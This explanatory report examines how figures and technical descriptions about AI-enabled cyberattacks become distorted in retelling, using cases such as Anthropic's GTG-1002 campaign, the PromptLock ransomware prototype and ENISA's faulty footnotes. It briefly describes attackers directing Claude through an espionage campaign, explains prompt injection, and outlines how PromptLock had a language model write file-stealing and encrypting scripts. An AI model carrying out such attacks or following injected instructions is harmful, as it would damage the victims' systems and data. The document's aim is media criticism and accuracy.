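CrowdStrike reported that attacks by adversaries that use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. CSIS repeats the figure accurately, as an increase in attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries", and adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. But in the preceding sentence, CSIS calls "the global scale of AI-enabled cybercrime" alarming, so the figure reads as a measure of crimes committed with AI.

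CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. Like the MIT ransomware paper, the figure is based on which group was behind each attack, whether or not anyone saw AI in a particular attack. It therefore doesn't support the headline "AI-enabled attacks up 89%", which an editor could produce just by moving "AI-enabled" from the adversaries to the attacks.

A count of attacks by groups known to use AI can rise steeply with almost no change in how criminals use AI. Suppose that in the first year analysts know of five such groups, which carry out 100 attacks. In the second year the same five carry out 110, and analysts discover that a sixth group, responsible for 79 attacks, once had a chatbot write an email. The total rises 89% to 189, although the only new evidence of AI use is that one email. A single active group can change the total this much. CSIS attributes more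 than 250 victims to Akira, a ransomware group it gives as an example of the criminals who stand to gain most from AI.

If CrowdStrike counted the same groups in both years, the 89% would mean that it recorded 89% more attacks by those groups. AI might be the reason, but the groups might also have recruited more people, or CrowdStrike might have gained customers and so seen more attacks. A percentage rise also doesn't show how many attacks there were, since increases from 100 to 189 and from 100,000 to 189,000 are both 89%.

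### IBM's 97%

The CFR article that quotes ENISA also says that 97% of "organizations surveyed" by IBM "reported an AI-related security incident and lacked proper AI access controls". If this were true, almost every organisation in the survey would have had an AI security incident by 2025.

According to IBM's announcement of its 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report, 13% of the organisations studied reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The study covered 600 organisations, so the 97% amounts to about 76 of them. If it applied to all 600, as in CFR's version, the number would be 582. The 600 aren't typical of organisations in general, because IBM chose ones that had suffered a data breach.

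The mistake may have come from the IBM phrase that CFR quotes, "reported an AI-related security incident and lacked proper AI access controls". It could mean that 97% of the organisations that reported an incident lacked these controls, or that 97% of all organisations both reported an incident and lacked the controls. Only the first reading fits IBM's other numbers.

CFR also used the figure as evidence that attackers are gaining ground with AI, but it concerns break-ins to companies' own AI systems, which an intruder can carry out with a stolen password and no AI. A more suitable figure from the same IBM study is that attackers had used AI in 16% of the breaches. That is close to a forecast CFR cites earlier in its paragraph, that generative AI would be involved in 17% of cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027. The gap between that forecast and 97% should have prompted someone to check.

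### How small changes add up

No writer in these chains had to be dishonest. "Phishing emails that KnowBe4's filter caught" is a clumsy phrase, so writers with little space tend to shorten it to "phishing." Each writer shortens the previous writer's version, until a percentage that described one company's customers is applied to the whole world, even though each writer changed only a word or two.

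A lost comparison group is harder to notice than a widened base. The word "worldwide" may lead readers to wonder how anyone could know, but Microsoft's sentence has only two percentages and a ratio. Nothing in it suggests that there was a third group, so readers have little reason to check. Someone who did suspect a problem could find the reference at the back, obtain the study and read all four click rates in its abstract in about ten minutes.

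Qualifying words differ in how much they protect the reader. Boutemeur and colleagues used "to some extent", which limits the claim itself, in the body of the review but dropped it from the summary. People kept copying "reportedly", which limits only the writer's responsibility for the claim. Such a hedge can help a doubtful number spread, because each writer can repeat the number without vouching for it.

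Both the phishing figure and the click rates also gained a more impressive source as they were repeated. KnowBe4's phishing figure became more credible when it was cited by ENISA, a public body with nothing to sell. The click rates already had a respectable source, since several of the researchers worked at Harvard, but a study of 101 volunteers is easy to dismiss. Microsoft made the rates seem to rest on far more data, because readers know that the company handles billions of emails.

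The most damaging changes happened early. ENISA's staff widened the scope of the phishing figure in their own document, and Microsoft dropped the human experts from the comparison before any journalist saw it. Petroc Sumner's team found a similar pattern in health news. Journalists who faithfully copied ENISA's summary or Microsoft's sentence still misinformed their readers. Paganini's retelling served readers best. It quoted the detailed text of the review rather than its summary.

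A statistic can also be repeated after its source has corrected it. CFR's article, published about a week after Anthropic's announcement, says the hackers who misused Claude carried out "thousands of actions per second". Within a day of the announcement, Anthropic had corrected that figure to thousands of requests in total.

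## How technical descriptions change as they are repeated

CFR's "thousands of actions per second" comes from a mistake that Anthropic made and then corrected. Reporters can also introduce errors themselves. They can copy a number exactly, but they have to explain how malware works in ordinary words, and the nearest ordinary word may mean something else.

### "Thousands of requests per second"

In its summary of the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November 2025, a day after publication, it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the change at the bottom of the page.

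The two speeds differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. The summary doesn't define a request, but Anthropic presumably meant a message from the attackers' framework to Claude. If Claude took five seconds to answer each one, three requests per second would keep about 15 copies of Claude busy, which a small team could plausibly run. Three thousand per second would need 15,000 copies. But a person couldn't match even the lower speed, so Anthropic's point about human hackers still held after the correction, and nothing around the wrong figure looked odd enough to make a journalist check it.

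SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign* still gave the old speed in October 2026, with no correction. The story quotes Anthropic on several points but paraphrases the speed as something Claude "could" do, which presents the peak speed of one campaign as a general ability of the model.

CFR, writing after the correction, also changed "requests" to "actions" in a sentence about stealing passwords and extracting data. One theft can take many requests to the model, so "actions" makes the attack sound even faster.

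The same article contrasts the attack with spending hundreds of hours working out how to "manually break into Anthropic's systems". The hackers used accounts on Anthropic's service to break into other organisations' systems, not Anthropic's. CFR's opening paragraph gets this right, so the error may come from the headline's shorthand, "Anthropic Hack".

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published after a congressional hearing on 17 December, gives the correct speed, quoting the phrase "sustained request rates of multiple operations per second" from Anthropic's full report. The mistake therefore seems to have been only in the summary, and SecurityWeek and CFR both quote sentences that appear in that summary. A wiki on AI risk also still gives the old speed.

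### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. The program contained fixed prompts and sent them to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model replied with short scripts, which PromptLock ran to list the computer's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. The same prompts could produce different scripts from one run to the next.

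ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress. It was a prototype from New York University, whose researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), by Md Raz and colleagues, describes the prototype. The researchers tested it under controlled conditions and left out any means of spreading to other machines, keeping long-term access to an infected one or using advanced techniques to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Bitcoin address in PromptLock's prompt traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, so a criminal could hardly have expected to collect a ransom there.

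ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team published two days after ESET's announcement, attributes the malware's behaviour to "prompt injection techniques". In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that another person's AI will read, such as an email, so that the AI follows them instead of its user's instructions. PromptLock's creators wrote the prompts and chose the model themselves, so they were not hijacking anyone else's AI. ThaiCERT probably took the phrase from the CyberScoop story it credits, whose web address contains the words "prompt injection".

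The wrong term also misleads readers about who is at risk. Prompt injection threatens organisations that use AI agents, and ThaiCERT's account ends with a warning, attributed to ESET, about agents with high-level access to systems. ESET's own article contains no such warning, though its researchers may have given one to CyberScoop. Malware like PromptLock would threaten any computer with files on it, whether or not the owner used AI.

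ThaiCERT also wrote that PromptLock worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, but ESET had found only Windows and Linux versions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scripts the model wrote could run on all three systems, but they are of little use on a Mac without a version of PromptLock to request them. ThaiCERT's headline also changed "first known" to "First-Ever".

Accounts of where the model ran are harder to follow. ESET wrote that PromptLock used the model "locally" through Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Most readers would take this to mean the victim's computer. Infosecurity Magazine also used "locally", but explained that the attacker connects the victim's network to a remote server that already has the model, which avoids downloading several gigabytes. "Locally" therefore seems to mean only that the model didn't run on an AI company's service. OpenAI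 couldn't have stopped the malware by revoking an API key in either case, but the model's location matters to defenders, who would look for a very large download if it ran on the victim's machine and for traffic to an unfamiliar server if it didn't.

Security researchers describe malware as "in the wild" when someone has used it against real victims. Neither ThaiCERT nor Infosecurity Magazine said this had happened with PromptLock, and both repeated that it looked like a proof of concept. But in explaining the remote server, Infosecurity Magazine refers to "the attacker" and "the compromised network", though there had been no attack. A writer who copied that explanation without the caveat would give readers the false impression that PromptLock had been used against a real victim.

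On 3 September ESET added an update saying that academic researchers had contacted it about their paper, whose prototype closely resembled the files ESET had found. ESET still called the samples "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". This is defensible if "ransomware" means any program built to encrypt files and demand money, and "AI-powered" means that the program uses a model as it runs. But Check Point had already used "AI-powered ransomware" for the work of FunkSec, a group with real victims. "Case" also suggests that someone was attacked, so "example" would have been safer.

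NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* then exaggerated in a different way, by presenting the prototype as a demonstration that language models "could autonomously execute complete cyberattacks". Raz and colleagues had left parts out of the prototype, and real attackers usually need at least some of them.

### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with mathematical results found by an internal version of Claude. Lattice cryptography protects data with puzzles about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect against future quantum computers. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice systems, and the other three support their security. This was research, and nobody's data was stolen.

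A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), saw the results in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters "asymptotically", meaning that the number of steps it needs grows more slowly than that of older attacks as the puzzle gets bigger. It can still need more steps at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack on a puzzle of size n takes 2 to the power n/5 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 1,024, the old attack takes about 2²⁰⁵ steps and the new one takes far more, 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At n = 16,384, the new attack takes fewer steps, 2²⁷⁴⁴ against about 2³²⁷⁷, but neither is feasible.

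These formulas are invented, but the panel found the same pattern. Against the actual standards, Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. The panel expects researchers to improve it and doesn't know whether they can make it a threat. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported the panel's estimate of far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and added that this would exceed the number of atoms in the universe even if every atom contained its own universe. That comparison is correct, since there would be around 10¹⁶⁰ atoms and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹.

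Slower growth in the computation an attack needs is an unfamiliar idea, and headline writers used "crack" and "break" instead. The Associated Press story that CBS News published as *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* kept the word "theoretical", and its second paragraph explains that nobody can currently use the findings in a practical attack. "Internet encryption" is also fair, since ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web. But software typically pairs ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so defeating ML-KEM alone wouldn't expose that traffic to today's computers.

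Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) phrased the claim as a question, which can't be false but still suggests that the claim might be true. According to the web address of a Guardian story from 30 November, Anthropic was about to announce that it "has cracked encryption". Web addresses often preserve an early headline, so the published one may have been more careful. The headline of Otto (2026), *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, was accurate. The full version ends "not a reason to worry", and according to the line beneath it, the research weakens the mathematics "only slightly".

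### Two sets of discoveries

Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies didn't identify the systems. The phrase could easily have referred to Anthropic's papers, since ML-KEM is also in use.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported the next day that the warning concerned a new discovery, separate from Anthropic's papers. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the discovery as "not in the same ballpark" as those papers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies said on 5 December that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses.

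| | Anthropic's published papers | Discoveries behind the officials' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | An internal Claude model | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Affects | Lattice cryptography | Other algorithms in use, reportedly elliptic curves |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Whitehouse declined to say |
| Technical details | Public | Withheld |

Some coverage did not clearly distinguish the warning from Anthropic's method. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports the British government's agreement with the NSA, then describes the method without mentioning that it was a separate matter. Most readers would conclude that the warning was about the method. The story appeared on the day Whitehouse spoke, so its writer may not have known the two were unrelated.

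A careful reader could have suspected the difference even before Whitehouse spoke. The NSA wanted people to move faster to the post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If its warning had been about lattices, it would have been telling people to adopt the systems it was worried about. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote on 2 December that the connection was unclear. They pointed out that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and that the agency had referred to "companies" in the plural. But they also described Anthropic's research as showing a model that "could potentially attack" lattice cryptography. The model had found a method that would take an enormous quantum computer to carry out.

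NIST (2026), the US standards agency responsible for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, added to the confusion on 3 December by referring to "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA" without distinguishing between them. It then said that, after assessing Anthropic's results, it was confident in its post-quantum standards. A journalist could quote that statement to reassure readers about the lattice papers, but it gave no reassurance about the algorithms behind the NSA's warning.

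Other stories went beyond what the NSA had said. The title of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is stronger than the agency's own wording, quoted in the article, that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems. The NSA and its partners had also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Tangermann then misreads a technical term. The NSA wrote that the companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries, which in security means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Tangermann first quotes the phrase correctly, but two paragraphs from the end of the NSA discussion recasts it as a warning that disclosure was the labs' "responsibility".

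Experts also had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's recommendations that a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography, an older method that protects web browsing and messaging, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He presented this as reading between the lines. The inference was uncertain because the NSA's current rules already excluded those curves from the classified systems it was addressing, so it had another reason to want them removed. Five days later, the New York Times reported that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Valsorda seems to have guessed well, but presenting his guess as the NSA's own finding would still have misreported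 the NSA.

For two weeks before this, people online had claimed that an AI had broken RSA, another widely used system. Elon Musk posted about hearing it from a "few people", according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had predicted that some algorithms held by AI labs would break systems in use, and people apparently repeated this as something that had already happened.

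The claims about RSA were false, but the labs did have an undisclosed discovery about encryption in use. The lattice papers made the rumours seem like only a garbled version of a harmless result, and people who dismissed the whole subject on 1 December understated what AI had found. Correcting that mistake can easily lead to overstating the later discovery, which Zvi objects to describing as "cracked".

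### Why corrections don't reach the copies

A publisher can correct its own page but usually can't find everyone who copied it. By then, reporters have moved on to other stories, and few editors would consider "several requests per second, not thousands" news. Suppose twenty outlets copy an error on the first day and two of them later fix it. Counting the corrected original, eighteen of the twenty-one pages are still wrong, so someone who picks one at random has an 86% chance of getting the wrong version.

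Readers who follow a report's links can still miss a correction. ThaiCERT's page has no correction and cites CyberScoop, so a reader who checks that source still has to take another step to reach ESET's update. A correction is also easier to miss at the end of an article. ESET put its update at the top, where a hurried reporter would see it. Infosecurity Magazine added the university's involvement at the bottom on 5 September and left its opening description of ransomware "currently in development" unchanged.

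Corrections can also contain errors. Infosecurity Magazine's update refers to an "initial belief it was criminal malware", although the story above it reports ESET's view that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept. NYU Tandon says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, but ESET dated its update eight days after the announcement. Both dates may be right if ESET waited to update the page.

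Strong statements also spread further than the softer versions that replace them. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, recounts that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, reacted to the NSA's warning with "do not ignore this" and later softened this to advice to follow the agency's guidelines. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal still went on to publish "breathless" stories.

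Outsiders can correct an account only if it includes details they can check. ESET published fingerprints for seven PromptLock files and described how the program worked, which presumably helped the researchers who had created it recognise it. Anthropic published no logs from the GTG-1002 campaign, so only Anthropic could establish how fast the attack ran. Outsiders couldn't check the NSA's account either, because it didn't name the algorithms.

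Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames this silence for much of the panic and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. Secrecy may make sense while people are replacing vulnerable software, since details could help attackers. But Anthropic and OpenAI say they won't publish their methods, and unless someone does, a journalist who describes the flaw incorrectly may never find out.

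## Whether AI-written text adds errors

People made mistakes in technical news long before language models could write it. Models can make the same mistakes, and they can also cite pages that never existed, which people rarely do by accident. Finding out whether AI makes the reporting worse overall would require giving people and models the same reports on attacks and comparing their summaries. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from individual cases and from tests on ordinary news.

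### How a model produces a false detail

A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, picking each from those it calculates are likely to come next, given its instructions, the source text and what it has written so far. The most likely continuation is usually the relevant detail if the source contains it, but if the detail is missing, the model may add whatever usually appears at that point in similar texts. For example, reports of break-ins often mention a phishing email, so a summary of a report that never explains how the intruder got in may mention one too.

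A model can also merge two sources. Suppose it is summarising a report on a gang that encrypted a clinic's files and another on a gang that stole a bank's passwords. A sentence that begins "The gang then" could continue with a detail from either report, so the summary may describe one gang that did both. A reader who checks only one of the two attacks will find a report that supports it.

A language model can easily invent links because they follow patterns. The address of a company's blog post usually combines the company's name, a word such as "blog" and a few words from the title, so a model can produce a plausible address for a page that doesn't exist. Coding assistants also invent names of software packages, and attackers can exploit this by publishing malicious packages under those names. Boutemeur and colleagues mention this attack, called "slopsquatting", in ENISA's 2025 threat review,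 and the review was later found to contain faulty links.

An AI assistant can give a working link that doesn't support its answer. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) includes an answer Google's Gemini gave when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. It also altered a quotation from a Radio France segment that was satire.

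### ENISA's faulty footnotes

ENISA published the threat review in October 2025 and another report in November. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* says that researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious of both. Many passages seemed inconclusive to them, and many of the source links didn't work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong. A post by hatr, a reporter who spoke to one of the researchers, indicates that this was the threat review.

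The number of broken links alone did not point to AI, because links also break when someone reorganises a website, but their wording did. One link, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard and is strict about using its own names. Another Microsoft link, still in the revised review, has Microsoft's name "secret-blizzard" in the address, although ENISA's sentence calls that group Turla.

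ENISA admitted "deficiencies" to the magazine Der Spiegel and took responsibility for them. It said that human errors had occurred and that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, the agency's explanation was that the AI had accidentally altered links during editing, and that the core content remained valid. (The same story opens by crediting the discovery to "an internal investigation", then names the outside researchers who made it.)

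The researchers saw strong signs that an AI had invented sources, but ENISA says the AI damaged real links. The APT29 link fits either explanation. ENISA's text calls the group APT29, so an AI tidying that text could have changed a genuine Microsoft address to match. If so, a real page exists and may well support the sentence, whereas an invented link may have no source at all. Comparing each faulty link with its replacement would probably show which explanation is right.

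ENISA edited the references in December 2025 and again in January 2026. The log at the back of the review describes each edit only as "References edited" and doesn't list the changed links or mention AI. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the revision as correcting "some links".

The researchers showed that the references were bad, not that the findings were false. Bad references still matter, though. Boutemeur and colleagues write that they link attacks to particular countries based solely on statements from national authorities and trusted security companies, "all referenced accordingly". If the reference for such a claim is bad, the reader has no evidence for it. But the review's overstated claim about AI phishing worldwide has no footnote, so checking links would not have exposed it. Nobody has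 shown whether a person or an AI wrote that sentence.

CISAC's opening goes too far in the other direction. It describes ENISA's reports and two other official documents as "built partly on research that did not exist", which remains unproven for ENISA's reports. The evidence for the other two is stronger. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. A US government assessment of children's health cited studies that did not exist, and the Washington Post found that dozens of its footnotes contained a marker typical of citations generated by OpenAI's software.

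Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, told Der Spiegel that "one click" would have been enough to notice ENISA's problem. A click on a random footnote had a 5% chance of hitting a faulty one. ENISA, which has a budget of around €27 million a year, could have checked fifty footnotes in under an hour, with about a 94% chance of finding at least one that was faulty.

### Error rates in tests

The closest substitutes for a test on attack reports are tests of how chatbots handle news. The latest is by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) gives the results, and *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the numbers of questions and systems. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*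 (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a larger test by Forum AI. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with questions about BBC stories, asked on the day the stories appeared. Fortune (2025) covers an older test by Columbia University's Tow Center. The table lists the tests by publication date, newest first.

| Test | Systems | Sample | What counted as a failure | Result |
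|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 (Huo; Abu-Fadel) | Six chatbots, four search engines | 30 questions based on foreign propaganda | Passing on the falsehood uncritically | Chatbots mostly debunked it and did better than search engines |
| Forum AI, May 2026 (Bloomberg Government) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | More than 3,100 questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of answers about elections |
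| Suzgun and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions | A wrong answer | Under 10% for the best systems, on multiple choice |
| EBU, October 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 2,709 answers | A "significant" issue, in a journalist's judgement | 45% of answers |
| Tow Center, March 2025 (Fortune) | Eight AI search tools | Excerpts from news articles | Failing to identify the article correctly | More than 60% of queries |

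The tests used different tasks, so the apparent drop in failure rates from 60% to under 10% in about a year isn't a trend. The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC's own data. In its first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the answers it collected for the EBU study that May and June.

EBU's 45% also counts answers with significant problems other than false statements. Journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant added to the source. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers and with accuracy in 20%. Gemini raised the average, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three combined. The graders worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their content, which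 may have made them strict.

The rate varied greatly with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and 46% for why the United States had bombed Yemen, a story with several actors and a complicated timeline. A report on a cyberattack usually resembles the last two stories more than the first, so the EBU's average may be too low for news of attacks, at least for the models of 2025.

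Multiple-choice tests also overstate a model's accuracy, because nobody writing a summary gets a list of answers to choose from. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. A system that scored 90% on multiple choice would then get about one in five answers wrong.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But outdated answers are a particular problem for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because so many reports are corrected late. For example, a chatbot could repeat Anthropic's original figure for the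 GTG-1002 campaign, "thousands of requests per second", which the company withdrew after a day.

Direct evidence on threat intelligence is thinner. *Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Emanuele Mezzi and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models on 350 threat intelligence reports and found that they did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length and were inconsistent and overconfident. Those models are now far out of date.

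All the tests in the table also predate the best models of December 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes, judging by the BBC's comparison and the NPR results, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for them on threat intelligence. None of the news tests had journalists answer the same questions, so they don't show whether an error rate of 20%, for example, is higher than that of careful or hurried people.

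### Two retellings of Unit 42's research

Unit 42's study, which found that AI malware rarely reaches real machines, is a good test case because it is public and short. The cloud security company Aviatrix published a summary of it, and the table compares some of the summary's claims with the study.

| Claim in Aviatrix's summary | What Unit 42 reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 405 samples reached production environments | The same | Supported |
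| Existing security methods were enough to detect them | The same | Supported |
| Unit 42 analysed the samples between December 2024 and June 2025 | Those are the dates of the endpoint records it searched | Wrong dates |
| Attackers used forged code signatures | Several samples had legitimate ones | At least partly wrong |
| Attackers gained higher privileges through COM hijacking, a way of abusing a Windows feature | One file used it to stay on the machine | Wrong purpose |
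| Attackers spread through networks with several versions of ransomware | No such movement | Confabulated |
| Attackers stole data and disrupted systems | Its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer | Contradicted |
| Prompt injection threatens Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers | No mention of either | Confabulated |

Aviatrix repeated Unit 42's numbers correctly but misdescribed the attacks. Unit 42 described five malware families and did not connect them. Aviatrix combined them into a single campaign, in which a fake AI application led to COM hijacking, then to ransomware and stolen passwords. Further down the same page, Aviatrix reported "no confirmed data exposure", which contradicts that account.

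One of the summary's errors makes Palo Alto Networks' products sound more effective than Unit 42 reported. The summary says they blocked all 12 samples "before execution". Unit 42 made that claim about the fake recipe program, but wrote that its products raised an alert for every variant of the FunkSec ransomware "that executed on an endpoint".

The page's layout may explain the merged campaign. It has a section for each stage of an attack, from first compromise to final impact, but Unit 42 had studied unrelated files, so there was no single attack to describe. A model would tend to fill such gaps, as would a person working from the same template. Nothing on the page identifies it as AI-written. All four of its sources are marked "Verified", but two are product manuals, and a genuine link to Unit 42 doesn't make the claims above it accurate. Aviatrix then explains how its own product would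 probably have contained "this AI-branded malware campaign".

Readers who notice such mistakes may also blame Unit 42. In a BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Security Arsenal's *Unit 42 2026 Global IR Report* (2026) summarizes a different publication, Unit 42's annual report on the incidents it handles. The post says the report found a "40% increase in file-less attacks", which run in memory without saving a program to disk, and adds that AI helps disguise the code. The 40% is best treated as unverified because the post doesn't give the period, the starting number or where the figure appears in the report.

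The code in the post is easier to check. It includes rules that tell security software what to look for, each with an identifier that should be a random string of digits and the letters a to f. The second rule's identifier contains the letter g three times, so software that checks the format would reject it. It also isn't random, because 31 of its 32 characters are the first identifier's characters moved on by one, so that "88c4" becomes "99d5".

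The second rule is supposed to detect scripts that AI keeps rewriting, but it only counts encoded commands in PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators, and raises an alarm if there are more than five in a minute. It also defines a filter that it never applies. According to its description, another script in the post offers to remove unauthorised AI keys, but its code only prints warnings.

Language models produce plausible filler like the invented identifier and the promised feature that isn't there. But the post doesn't say that an AI wrote it, and its byline names only the company's team. A careless person could also have made up the identifier by typing characters in sequence.

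### AI as a checker

Bad reporting doesn't require AI. Petroc Sumner's team documented exaggeration in health news in 2014, years before chatbots could have caused it. Some people therefore see more promise in using AI to catch errors that people miss.

Google's AI Overview rejected the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Techzine said the feature "automatically checks information", but the feature may only have been repeating the claim's critics. In NPR's test, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

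The chatbots' own results are more encouraging. In one question, NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Catching false premises in this way could also help a journalist who asks how LockBit's AI decides when to encrypt files, since no evidence shows that LockBit has such an AI. But the monastery shelling was world news, and fact-checkers had presumably written about it. For an obscure technical claim, the model may find only pages that repeat it, as could easily have happened with the 80% phishing figure in late 2025.

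A safer method is to give the model both the summary and the primary report, and ask it to copy the sentence from the report that supports each claim. The user then searches the report for that exact sentence, because models sometimes alter quotations, as Gemini did with Radio France. The model would return nothing for Aviatrix's claim about Kubernetes, or a sentence that isn't in Unit 42's study. It would return a real sentence for the claim about COM hijacking, but one about a different purpose, so someone still has to read the matches.

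This method can't catch a mistake in the primary report itself. Catching the errors in the MIT ransomware paper would also have required giving the model the CISA advisories in the footnotes and instructing it to add up the columns. An ordinary link checker, without AI, could have flagged ENISA's dead links before publication.

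## What the errors do to defenders' priorities

A security team has limited money and time, so whatever it spends on an imaginary threat is unavailable for a real one. CSIS argues that defenders who fixate on hypothetical AI attacks through unknown software flaws "risk preparing for the wrong fight", but it names no organisation that has done so. A test of the argument would compare how intruders get in with what security chiefs pay for, then examine whether the reporting caused any mismatch.

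### How intruders get in

Incident responders mostly find ordinary weaknesses. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, while Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* cover those companies' own investigations. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's figure for stolen logins.

| Investigators | Cases | Began with an exploited software flaw | Stolen logins and weak identity controls |
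|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% as the first step, 39% at any step |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 cases, October 2024 to September 2025 | 22% | Played a material role in almost 90% |
| Mandiant | Investigations during 2025 | 32% | 9% as the first step |

The last column varies because the companies count different things. Verizon's 13% may exclude cases where a criminal phishes a password and then logs in with it, because phishing came first. Palo Alto Networks counts any identity weakness that mattered, including accounts with more access than their owners needed. Elsewhere in the same report, it calls such weaknesses a determining factor in "over half" of intrusions. Palo Alto Networks also sells identity security through CyberArk, so it has a commercial interest in the larger figure.

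Patching is poor too. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of those on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reports in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that seven of the nine significant incidents it handled that year began with an exploited flaw.

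None of these figures shows how much AI contributed, because they count an exploited flaw the same way whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. But Mandiant judges that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and it attributes most intrusions to human and systemic failures.

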